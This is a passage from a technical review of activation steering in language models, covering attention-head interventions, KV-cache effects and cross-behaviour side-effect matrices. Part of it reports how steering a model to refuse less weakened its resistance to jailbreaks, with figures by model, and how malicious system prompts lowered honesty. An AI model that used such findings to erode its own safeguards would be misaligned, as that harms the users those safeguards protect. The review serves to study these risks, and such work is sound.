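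All these figures are for steering queries. Adding a vector to a head's output changes the keys and values of later heads as well as their queries, and it also affects the feed-forward blocks. Luo and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Where the redirected attention comes from

A head's attention weights sum to one, so when one token gains attention, others lose it. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) used models that answer questions about audio recordings to test whether the attention comes from tokens competing for the same role.

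In each recording, six people speak in turn, and the model must describe what one of them talks about. Without intervention, the models described the right speaker less often than chance. Das chose 100 heads whose attention followed the speaker named in the question. In these heads, Das added a number $B$ to the attention scores of every token in one speaker's segment and subtracted $B$ from those in the other five. The models then described the chosen speaker in 91% to 99% of trials.

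In one of the models, Ultravox, Das measured where the chosen segment's extra attention came from. At $B = 5$, where the intervention already had nearly its full effect, only 17.3% of the extra attention came from the five competing segments, while 41.6% came from the prompt text and 41.2% from the attention sink.

An attention sink is a token, here the marker at the start of the input, that receives a lot of attention but carries no information about the content. Sinks are useful because the softmax forces every head to attend to something. When no token is relevant to a head, the head can put most of its attention on the sink and so add little to the residual stream.

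Simple arithmetic explains why so little came from the competitors. Suppose the chosen segment has 2% of a head's attention, its competitors 10%, and the prompt and sink 88%. The intervention multiplies the first share by $e^B$, divides the second by $e^B$, and leaves the third alone before rescaling:

| $B$ | Chosen segment | Competing segments | Prompt and sink | Share of the gain taken from competitors |
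|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 10% | 88% | – |
| 2 | 14% | 1% | 85% | 71% |
| 5 | 77% | <1% | 23% | 13% |

The competitors can lose only the 10% they started with, so a strong intervention has to take the rest from elsewhere. Das found the same pattern, with 82% of the gain at $B = 2$ coming from the other segments. PASTA and InstaBoost also change attention scores by fixed amounts, so they probably also take attention from the sink when they are strong.

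Taking attention from the sink can make a nearly inactive head add much more to the residual stream, though it doesn't deprive the head of information. Taking attention from the prompt is more obviously harmful because the prompt contains the instructions. Das suggests biasing the sink alone to see how much of the steering effect remains, but has not run this experiment.

The selected heads were also disturbed more than random heads from the same layers. At $B = 5$, they lost at least a tenth of the attention on their focus tokens in 75.8% of cases, compared with 54.7% for the random heads. Das suggests this may be because the selected heads spread their attention over more focus tokens, 9.5 on average compared with 5.2. Das measured all these shifts in attention only with 100 heads.

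### Attention entropy by depth

Attention can also become more or less concentrated. Entropy measures this for one head at token $i$:

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\ln a_{ij}$$

Attention entropy is zero when all the attention goes to one token and 2.08 when it is spread evenly over eight. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) measured it in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* while suppressing attention in Pythia-410M, a small model with 24 layers of 16 heads. They set the attention blocks' output to zero from a chosen layer to the end of the model, at every token of the prompt except the last. They then averaged the entropy over all heads in the top 12 layers.

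One prompt began "While neural networks excel at pattern recognition". For the token "recognition", entropy in the top layers fell sharply when attention was left running in the first three layers instead of the first two. It stayed in this lower range when suppression started even later. The heads in the top layers seem to depend on something that attention in the third layer supplies to concentrate on particular tokens.

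Suppression that started in a later layer also generally changed the model's predictions less, though not at every step. This suggests that an early intervention can reorganise attention throughout the model, while a late one has fewer layers left to affect. But the entropy results come from two tokens of one prompt, and Nishikawa and colleagues use entropy to describe attention, not to explain what causes the model's behaviour. Entropy also doesn't show which tokens receive the attention, so a head that concentrates on the wrong token can have the same entropy as one that works normally.

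Moving the starting layer from the bottom of the model to the top reduces the number of suppressed heads from 384 to 16. However, this also changes the depth of the intervention, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of heads.

### What stays in the key-value cache

Software usually keeps the cache between turns of a conversation, so the model may still use keys and values from a steered first answer when it writes its twentieth, even if the steering has stopped. Removing them requires rerunning the model over the whole conversation without steering.

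Experiments by Herbster and colleagues suggest that the stored prompt can matter more than the steering of the answer itself. In their tests with malicious system prompts, they added the fixed vector to Llama-3.3-70B either at every token or only at the tokens of the answer, with the same layer and strength in both cases:

| Score out of 100 | Malicious prompt, no steering | Only the answer steered | Prompt and answer steered | Benign prompt, no steering |
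|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 24 | 38 | 75 | 93 |
| Compassion | 25 | 62 | 78 | 81 |

Steering only the answer gave about a quarter of the honesty gain and 70% of the compassion gain that came from steering both the prompt and the answer. Herbster and colleagues think that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to write. The instruction's keys and values would already be different when the answer's first token attends to them. Steering only the answer usually kept coherence slightly higher.

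Stored changes can build up, mainly across layers. A steered token carries its shift into the next layer, where heads can add to it by reading the values of other steered tokens, so the layer above starts from a larger shift. Longer text adds less, because a head takes a weighted average of the stored values. If a head's attention weights stay about the same, a thousand equally shifted tokens shift its output no further than one such token that receives all its attention.

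The steered share of the text grows toward 100% as the model writes. If steering starts with the answer and the prompt has 500 tokens, half of the stored tokens are steered after 500 tokens of answer and 90% after 4,500. Steering also affects later output through the words the model has already written, and this effect has no such limit, because a model that has repeated a phrase several times becomes more likely to repeat it again.

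Herbster and colleagues' conversations fit this account. Over ten turns of compassion steering with a fixed vector at every token, the activations stayed about the same distance from normal, but the share of four-token sequences repeated within a single answer rose from about 4% to 18%, and coherence declined. With the better of their selective methods, repetition and coherence both stayed stable. They steered a whole layer of the residual stream, so they did not vary the number of heads.

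*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B in 20-turn conversations, keeping the cache throughout. The model had to stay on a given concept and write fluently. With the ordinary method, which adds a difference of averages, the share of replies that did both fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck repeating itself. The share fell from 93% to 80% with the paper's own method and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt.

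The ordinary method was already doing badly in the first turn, so its decline doesn't show how a well-tuned intervention would behave. The decline could come from the cached keys and values, the repetitive text, or both. Running the unsteered model over the finished text and letting it continue would help separate these causes, because the text would be the same but the cache would differ. The experiment compared methods, not numbers of heads.

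*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the cached keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt, and does not intervene again as the model writes. The paper argues that ordinary steering can amplify its own effects from layer to layer and token to token. A single edit avoids this because the model doesn't pass the stored vectors through its layers again. Some feedback must remain, though, because the edited keys and values influence those of the new text.

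Keys are much more fragile than values. When *Knowledge Packs* (2026) edited both, coherence dropped to 27% at a strength of 1. Many models rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so adding keys from different positions produces meaningless vectors. Values are not rotated, and the paper then steered with values alone. Editing them only in the middle third of the layers worked as well as editing them in every layer. Neither this comparison of layers nor the argument for editing the cache once, which concerns timing, tests the effect of the number of heads.

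### The first few tokens

Steering can change a model's next-token probabilities more at the start of an answer than later on. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the original and steered models' predictions at each token of a fixed set of answers. It tested one steering vector that made the models more compliant and another that made them answer in JSON. In both Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, the KL divergence between the original and steered predictions was largest in the first few tokens, then quickly settled at a lower level.

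The first tokens often determine what kind of answer follows. Suppose steering raises the probability that an answer opens with a curly bracket, as JSON does, from 5% to 60%. The divergence between the steered and unsteered models at that token is about 1.1 nats. Once the bracket is written, both models predict JSON. If one gives the most likely next token a probability of 97% and the other 98%, the divergence is only about 0.002 nats.

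Both models were given the same fixed text, so a low divergence later on doesn't mean that the answer has returned to its original course. When the steered model writes freely, it may begin differently and then continue as the original model would have from that opening. Most of the answer can therefore change even though steering has a large direct effect on only a few tokens. Xiong and colleagues argue more broadly that steering for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's safety behaviour, because whether the model refuses depends heavily on how its answer begins.

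A brief intervention at the start of the text may be enough. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compared steering only the opening, sometimes just one token, with steering every token. Across four models and five tasks, the short interventions often preserved more of the models' general ability at a similar level of control. One token can have a lasting effect partly because every later token can attend to its altered keys and values in the cache. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, steering an existing token changes a head's output exactly as adding a token to the prompt would.

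This also offers another explanation for why Eshraghi and colleagues kept most of the effect on toxicity while steering only half the tokens. The unsteered tokens could still attend to the steered ones. Xiong and colleagues steered the residual stream, and *One Token Can Be Enough* varied the duration and strength of steering, so neither study shows whether using fewer heads would reduce the early peak in divergence.

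### Displacement, cross-entropy and length

Herbster and colleagues also measured how the activations and the text changed as steering got stronger. For the activations, they tracked how far they moved along the steering direction and the total length of the change. For the text, they tracked the number of tokens in the answer and the cross-entropy of its first 50 tokens under the unsteered model with a benign prompt.

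Both measures of movement grew steadily with the strength of a fixed vector. In Qwen3.6-27B, the fixed vector left activations about 50 standard deviations from those of normal honest answers and about 100 from those of normal compassionate ones. The selective methods moved activations much less, because they bring an activation to a target or reflect it across a boundary instead of adding the same amount every time. With these methods, activations stayed close to normal for compassion and were at most about 15 standard deviations from normal for honesty.

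In Llama-3.3-70B, increasing the intervention's strength usually lowered cross-entropy at first, as the answers came to resemble those of the well-behaved model. Cross-entropy was lowest near the strength that also had the best scores from the judge model. The exception was the fixed vector for honesty, whose cross-entropy rose at the higher strengths. In Qwen, the cross-entropy of the selective methods stayed well above that of normal answers, so this measure can't identify the best strength in every model.

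Steering can also fail by making answers too long. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama towards compassion with a fixed vector, answers grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at strengths of 4 and above. They capped answers at 1,024 tokens, so many probably hit the limit and would have gone on longer. A model ends an answer by choosing a special token, and strong steering may make that token too unlikely. A measure taken over the first 50 tokens can't detect this increase in length.

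However, answer length isn't a reliable warning. It stayed stable in Llama under honesty steering, and in Qwen the fixed vector didn't lengthen the answers even when it moved the activations very far. A change in length can also be intended, as with CREST, which aims to shorten reasoning. The Llama and Qwen measurements again come from steering one whole layer of the residual stream, not from varying the number of heads.

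### Steering different shares of the heads

The closest thing to a test of breadth comes from Luo and colleagues, who steered different groups of heads in Llama-3.1-8B towards truthfulness at the same strength:

| Heads steered | Truthfulness score | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| The riskiest 20% | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| The other 80% | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| All | 65.6 | 29.3 |

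Steering about 820 heads raised truthfulness by 12.1 points and lowered accuracy by 16.3, while steering about 200 raised truthfulness by 8.4 and lowered accuracy by 29.1. Steering fewer heads therefore doesn't always do less damage. The effects of the two groups nearly add up to the effect of steering all the heads, which raised truthfulness by 19.5 points, compared with a sum of 20.5, and lowered accuracy by 43.6, compared with 45.4.

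Heads are usually chosen because their activations best separate truthful from untruthful examples. When Luo and colleagues steered only these heads, accuracy fell less than when they steered the same number of high-risk heads, but truthfulness also rose less. The heads that redirect attention most seem to account for much of both the benefit and the harm.

However, they compared these groups only by truthfulness and accuracy and did not report how much attention each group lost. Das also varied the number of heads. Steering 25, 50 and 100 heads in Ultravox succeeded in 28%, 69% and 98% of trials, but Das traced the source of the attention only for 100. None of these studies measured attention loss, cache changes, per-token KL divergence or displacement for different numbers of heads while keeping the layers and total strength fixed, so any link between the number of heads and these internal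 changes is an inference.

The number of layers whose cached keys and values can change depends on the lowest steered layer, not on how many heads are steered, although steering more heads probably makes the total push larger. In the example model, steering 3 heads in layer 20 can alter the cache in the same 12 layers as steering all 32 heads there. Adding a single head in layer 2 would raise the count to 30 layers.

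## Whether a narrow intervention has narrow effects on behaviour

An intervention can be narrow because it changes few components or few behaviours. Changing few components may still change several behaviours, because one head can have several functions and later layers may use one direction for several behaviours. This matters because part of the case for steering a few selected heads is the hope that it will change fewer behaviours. Most studies that measure side effects across many behaviours steer the residual stream, so their evidence about heads is indirect.

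### A matrix of 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) conducted the widest survey, in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They listed 67 behaviours, including initiative, empathy, thoroughness, the use of analogies and the detection of harmful intent. They then steered a model on one behaviour at a time and scored its answers on all 67. The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

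They did this for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They added each steering vector, a difference of averages, to the residual stream at one middle layer and at every token. A side effect can appear only on prompts that allow it, so they used 96 prompts from six sets: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about documents, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests.

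Each behaviour was steered over the widest range of strengths, both towards and against it, at which the text's perplexity under the unsteered model rose by at most 20% and the text did not become too repetitive. Four answers to each prompt were generated at each of five strengths across this range, and a judge model scored them, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

To fill in the cell for steered behaviour $i$ and measured behaviour $j$, they fit a straight line to the scores for each prompt. Its slope is

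$$\hat\beta_{ij} = \frac{\sum (\alpha-\bar\alpha)\,s_j(\alpha)}{\sum(\alpha-\bar\alpha)^2}$$

where $s_j(\alpha)$ is the score of an answer at strength α. The cell $M_{ij}$ is the average slope over all the prompts. Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average scores for empathy are 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.3. The slope is 1.2/10 = 0.12. Over the whole range, which is 4 units wide, the score changes by 0.48.

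Steering reliably changed the targeted behaviour for 52 of the 67 behaviours in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. Each of these interventions also significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average. The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range, and the largest in Gemma-3-4B exceeded one point. For example, steering that model to explain policies more clearly raised its initiative score by 1.09 points. In a smaller check, steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects come from the particular directions used, not from disturbing the model in general.

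Steering initiative in Gemma-3-4B affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected only 9. Both interventions added one vector at the same layer, so the difference can't come from how many components were changed. Steering strength might explain some of it, because each behaviour had its own range of strengths.

The number of side effects also depends on how finely one divides behaviour. A single pattern, in which answers become more elaborate or more terse, accounts for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. By one measure, the whole matrix has fewer than five independent dimensions. A push towards minimal answers predictably reduces the number of examples, and the 22 side effects may be a few changes counted several times. But steering seems to make these behaviours move together, because they vary much more independently in unsteered text, where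 the largest pattern accounts for only 9% to 10% of the variation.

The scores depend heavily on the judge. A second judge model from another family agreed closely with the first on a subset of answers, but the human check was weaker. One researcher rated answers for 15 of the behaviours, starting from a language model's draft ratings and without seeing the judge's scores. Only four of the 15 behaviours reached the level of agreement the researchers had set in advance.

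### Why similar directions don't predict side effects

One might expect two behaviours to affect each other if their steering vectors point in similar directions. Some researchers therefore check the cosine similarity between a new steering vector and the refusal vector before trusting that the new one is safe.

Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity predicts effects on behaviour poorly. For behaviours left out of the fit, it explained 6% of the variation in effects in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. The best of several refined versions reached 23%, but they could identify it only after measuring the matrix of effects. In Gemma-3-4B, similarity to the refusal vector was at most weakly correlated with the measured effect on refusal, with correlations of 0.01, 0.24 and 0.05 in three checks.

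The side effects of steering are often asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The similarity of two steering vectors is the same whichever comes first, so it can't predict this difference in sign.

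In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry by removing directions from the residual stream instead of adding them. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main experiments used five categories of request that models refuse, such as sexual content, copyright violations and deception. They represented each category by two directions, removed one category's directions at one layer, and measured how much the model's preference for refusing over complying changed in the other categories.

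Removing the directions for one category often affected the other categories about as much as the one targeted. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for deceptive requests and for requests against policy had widespread effects, while those for harmful requests and sexual content had more local ones. Categories whose directions overlapped more were more likely to interact, but the overlap did not reliably predict how strongly. Effects tended to be larger when the removed directions were close to those associated with the final decision to refuse or comply. All five categories end in that decision, so large effects across them are less surprising than they would be between, say, empathy and coding style.

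### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

The asymmetry makes sense if producing a behaviour and recognising it involve different directions. Ong and colleagues built their forecasting method on this distinction. It has three parts:

- the steering vector $v_i$, which produces behaviour $i$;
- a probe $r_j$, trained four or five layers later to predict the judge's score for behaviour $j$;
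- a matrix $W$, which estimates how a change at the steered layer will look by the time it reaches the probe's layer.

They train the probes and $W$ on ordinary text from the unsteered model. The forecast for a cell is then

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

A made-up example with two numbers per vector shows how effects can be asymmetric. Suppose $W$ changes nothing, thoroughness has the steering vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, −1), and disclosing uncertainty has the steering vector (0, 1) and the probe (1, 1). Each steering vector raises its own behaviour by 1. The thoroughness vector also raises the disclosure of uncertainty by 1, whereas the uncertainty vector lowers thoroughness by 1. Yet the steering vectors have a cosine similarity of zero, so someone relying on that measure would predict that neither vector would affect the other behaviour.

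The method needs at most about 2,000 unsteered answers per model, compared with the roughly 128,000 steered answers behind each full matrix. To test it, Ong and colleagues left out one behaviour at a time and compared the predicted order of its side effects with the measured order. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect prediction. They included only behaviours that the probes could recognise fairly well. The ranges below cover the three models:

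| Method | Newly steered behaviour | Newly measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.14–0.28 | 0.14–0.23 |
| Probe without $W$ | 0.25–0.34 | 0.22–0.29 |
| Full forecast | 0.35–0.39 | 0.27–0.37 |
| Copying the most similar behaviour already measured | 0.47–0.52 | 0.32–0.52 |
| Estimated reliability of the measurements | 0.83–0.91 | 0.79–0.89 |

The full forecast is more accurate than cosine similarity but much less accurate than measurement noise would allow. Ong and colleagues call side effects "largely predictable", which seems optimistic for correlations below 0.4. The forecast is more useful for predicting the direction of the largest predicted effects. For the top tenth, it correctly predicted whether steering would strengthen or weaken the behaviour in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Most of the remaining error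 seems to come from the probes, since replacing the estimate from $W$ with the actual shift in activations improved the forecast only a little.

The size of a side effect depends more on which behaviour it affects than on which behaviour was steered. The affected behaviour explains 34% to 49% of the variation in size, while the steered behaviour explains only 5% to 15%. In Gemma-3-4B, six of the nine strongest side effects were on initiative or on giving examples. Some behaviours apparently shift easily no matter which behaviour is steered. If later layers make them sensitive, steering fewer heads may not prevent these shifts.

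### Steering against excessive refusal

The prompts in the matrix include borderline requests but no jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé tested jailbreaks. They used five methods to steer four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to refuse fewer harmless requests. All five methods changed the activations at one chosen layer and token position, not at selected heads.

They used 256 training examples, and used 100 others to choose the intervention strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. To preserve proper refusals, they also trained the methods on examples of models refusing harmful requests. Their jailbreak test combined 25 jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful requests, giving 2,500 cases. A separate safety model judged whether the answers were harmful.

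Steering with a difference of averages gave these results:

| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU accuracy | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 84% → 92% | 55% → 48% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen-7B | 84% → 94% | 62% → 59% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama-3B | 68% → 100% | 49% → 50% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma-2B | 63% → 81% | 29% → 29% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

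The steered models stayed nearly as safe as before on plain harmful requests, but their safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 percentage points. One method removes the direction for excessive refusal after separating it from the direction for proper refusal. Even this method lowered safety under jailbreaks by 9 to 25 points. Leaving the examples of proper refusal out of the training data made little difference.

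Goyal and Daumé suggest that safety is lost because jailbreaks disguise harmful requests, and the models' activations for these requests are close to those for harmless ones. An intervention that makes the model comply with harmless requests would then also make it comply with the disguised ones. Their evidence is a plot of the activations along the two main directions of variation, which shows that the requests look similar along those directions but not that this similarity causes the loss of safety.

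The same pattern appeared when the aim was instead to make models rely on a supplied text over their own memory. With a vector computed as a difference of averages, Qwen answered from the text 80% of the time instead of 55%, and its accuracy without a text hardly changed (42% before and 40% after). But when the text was irrelevant and misleading, accuracy fell from 25% to 4%, because the vector pushed the model towards the text whether or not the text was reliable.

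In both cases, the side effect was the intended change appearing where it was unwanted. A test that covers many behaviours but uses only ordinary prompts would miss this. Steering fewer heads might not prevent it, since the intervention would still apply the same change to those heads whether the request was harmless or disguised.

### Differences between models

A side effect found in one model may not appear in another. *SteeringControl* (2025), a benchmark that scores steered behaviours separately from others that may shift as a result, found that both the success of steering and its side effects vary by model.

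Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, modified activations to reduce social bias. This suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. The aggregate scores did not show this difference.

A score that counts only how often a model contradicts a stereotype doesn't show whether steering made the model stereotype less. Suppose a model completes sentences about social groups with a stereotype 50% of the time, the opposite of the stereotype 30% of the time, and something unrelated 20% of the time. If steering cuts stereotypes to 35% and the opposites rise to 45%, it has worked. If it instead cuts unrelated completions to 5%, the opposites also rise to 45%, but the model stereotypes people as often as before.

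Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning compresses activations into fewer directions, which makes unrelated behaviours harder to separate. Even if this explanation is wrong, the finding matters in practice because most people use fine-tuned models.

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested whether three steering methods work beyond the few models on which researchers usually report results. They used up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One method, DoLa, compares the model's final predictions with those of an earlier layer. On a measure of how much probability a model gives to true answers, DoLa raised Llama 7B from 41% to 52%, left Llama 3 8B at 49%, and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 63% to 46%. The original DoLa paper reported results only for the first Llama family.

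The other two methods try to replace worked examples in the prompt with a vector. For instance, a model given a vector for "country to capital" should answer "Paris" to "France" without seeing any examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected heads, which one adds to the residual stream at a single layer. A task vector replaces the residual stream at that layer instead. Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks, such as antonyms, past tenses and translation, and compared accuracy with what each model achieved from five examples:

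| Method | Reached half of five-example accuracy | Reached 90% of it | Reached all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% of cases | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% | 16% |

Each case covers one model on one task. The results for the best settings are somewhat inflated, because these are the settings that scored highest on the 50 test items.

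The number of heads needed also varied by task and model. Function vectors for facts, grammar and translation into English usually worked best with few heads, while translation out of English improved with 64 or 128. In Mistral-7B, the vector for capitals had little effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's total. A set of heads that is large enough in one model may therefore be too small in another. These are counts of the heads used to build the vector. They don't show how many heads one should steer, because the intervention always changes the residual stream at one layer.

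Da Silva and colleagues did not measure side effects, but the intended effect varied so much between models that it would be risky to assume that an intervention with few side effects in one model will have few in another. In Ong and colleagues' matrices, safety-related behaviours were also linked to quite different behaviours in Gemma than in Qwen.

### From few heads to few behaviours

Many heads do more than one job. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small by breaking the outputs of each attention layer into simpler features. For each head, they looked at the ten features it contributed to most. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks. They confirmed this for one head in layer 10, which helps copy digits from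 earlier in the text and also helps complete web addresses. Removing it harmed both tasks more than removing any other head in that layer did.

*Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that names the next item in a sequence, forms acronyms, copies an earlier word, and predicts a number larger than an earlier one. In translation models, *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found that modifying a few "general-purpose" heads improved performance on several language pairs and kinds of problem. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) suggests that heads may take on more functions as models grow, which would make single-head interventions less precise in larger models.

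*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) provides the clearest evidence from steering heads. In one of its stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then the owner moves it to Juniper Lane. The model must predict where Alice would look for the truck. Sahin et al. patched each head of Qwen2.5-14B and found heads that encode whether Alice's belief is out of date.

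The same heads responded to two tasks that involve no beliefs. In one, the model had to say what a photograph taken before a truck moved shows. In the other, it had to give a value in a Python program where a variable was either a separate copy of a list, which keeps its old values when the original changes, or another name for the same list. Across all 1,920 heads, the effects of patching in the three tasks correlated at 0.76 to 0.87.

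They then steered 22 of the heads they had found with the belief task, about 1% of the total. On belief stories, a direction computed from those stories shifted the gap between the scores of the two possible answers by 20.9 relative to a random direction of the same length, compared with 23.2 for a direction from photographs and 15.6 for one from code. The belief direction had 68% as much effect on the photograph task as the photograph direction did, and 36% as much effect on the code task as the code direction did. Applying each head's direction to a different head almost eliminated the effect.

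So steering these 22 heads to change how a model reasons about beliefs will also change how it reads photographs and programs. The heads may well do only one thing, which is to signal whether to use the old information or the new, but many tasks need that signal. Similarly, choosing the three heads that Izawa and colleagues found for six personas does little to separate one persona from another, so most of the separation has to come from the direction.

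There is also evidence that heads can be specific to a task. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters (2024)* identified heads in GPT-2 XL that carry particular relations and removed them. Removing the 38 heads for "country to capital" lowered accuracy on capitals from 88% to zero but hardly changed accuracy on an unrelated control task. Removing 38 random heads left accuracy on capitals at 86%. Removing 27 heads that turn nouns into pronouns lowered accuracy on that task from 71% to 53%, and on four control tasks only from 72% to 69%. But removing 133 heads that copy names also lowered accuracy on that relation's control task, from 71% to 60%. Each relation had only one to four control tasks, so these tests could easily miss side effects on other tasks. In projective steering, for example, the heads used for spatial questions also affected general questions.

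Choosing heads can keep out unrelated information from other heads, but it can't prevent every side effect. If later layers use the wanted part of the vector for several behaviours, as they seem to with out-of-date beliefs and photographs, the intervention can affect all of those behaviours, however few heads supply that part.

Steering more heads could even reduce side effects. In Ong and colleagues' forecasting formula, one can split a vector added after an attention block into the parts that come from each head, and the predicted side effect becomes a sum over heads:

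$$\hat M_{ij} = \sum_h (W\,W_O^h v_i^h)\cdot r_j$$

Suppose one head adds 3 to the target behaviour and 2 to an unwanted one, while another adds 2 to the target and subtracts 2 from the unwanted one. Steering both adds 5 to the target with no side effect. Getting 5 from the first head alone requires steering it 1.67 times as strongly, which raises the unwanted behaviour by 3.3. If the second head instead added 4 to the unwanted behaviour, steering both would raise it by 6, and steering the first head alone would be better. Ong and colleagues did not forecast target and unwanted effects separately, but doing so could help choose heads based on both.

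### A direct test

A direct test would produce the same intended effect with 3, 50 and 400 heads and measure all the other behaviours each time. Genadi and colleagues did part of this by varying both the number of heads and the strength of the intervention. But they measured side effects mainly through accuracy and KL divergence, which don't show which other behaviours changed.

In a model with 1,024 heads, one could rank the heads once for each target behaviour, compute every head's direction by the same method, and take the top 3, 50 and 400. One would then adjust each set's intervention strength until the judge's score for the target behaviour rose by the same amount, such as half a point. Three heads may be too few to produce a large effect, so the comparison should use two or three effect sizes that every set can reach.

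The number of layers needs a separate control. Three heads can all be in one layer, but 400 heads take up at least 13 layers if each layer has 32 heads. A second comparison should therefore steer 1, 3, 10 and 32 heads within a single layer, so that only the number of heads and the resulting vector change. Both comparisons also need controls that steer randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

The main result would be the average size of the changes in the other 66 behaviours, not the number of significant changes. That number depends on how many answers are scored, and a single shift towards longer answers can produce significant changes in many behaviours. Reporting the changes with and without that shift would help. The scoring should also cover jailbreaks, misleading texts, coherence and benchmark accuracy, because the matrix alone would miss the failures that Goyal and Daumé found.

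The test is feasible. With 96 prompts, five strengths and four answers per prompt at each strength, one row of the matrix takes 1,920 answers. Ten target behaviours at three numbers of heads would take 57,600, less than half of what Ong and colleagues generated for each model, though the random sets would add to this. Their design could detect changes of about 0.1 points in a single cell, so small differences between sets of heads would show up only in averages over many behaviours.

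If intervening on three heads changed the other behaviours less than intervening on 400 did, with the same effect on the target, and this held in several model families, it would be good evidence that changing fewer components has narrower effects. If the differences disappeared when the heads' combined vectors matched, the direction of those vectors would be the more likely explanation. The result may also differ between targets, so the ten targets should include some like initiative, which had many side effects, and some like detecting harmful intent, which had few.
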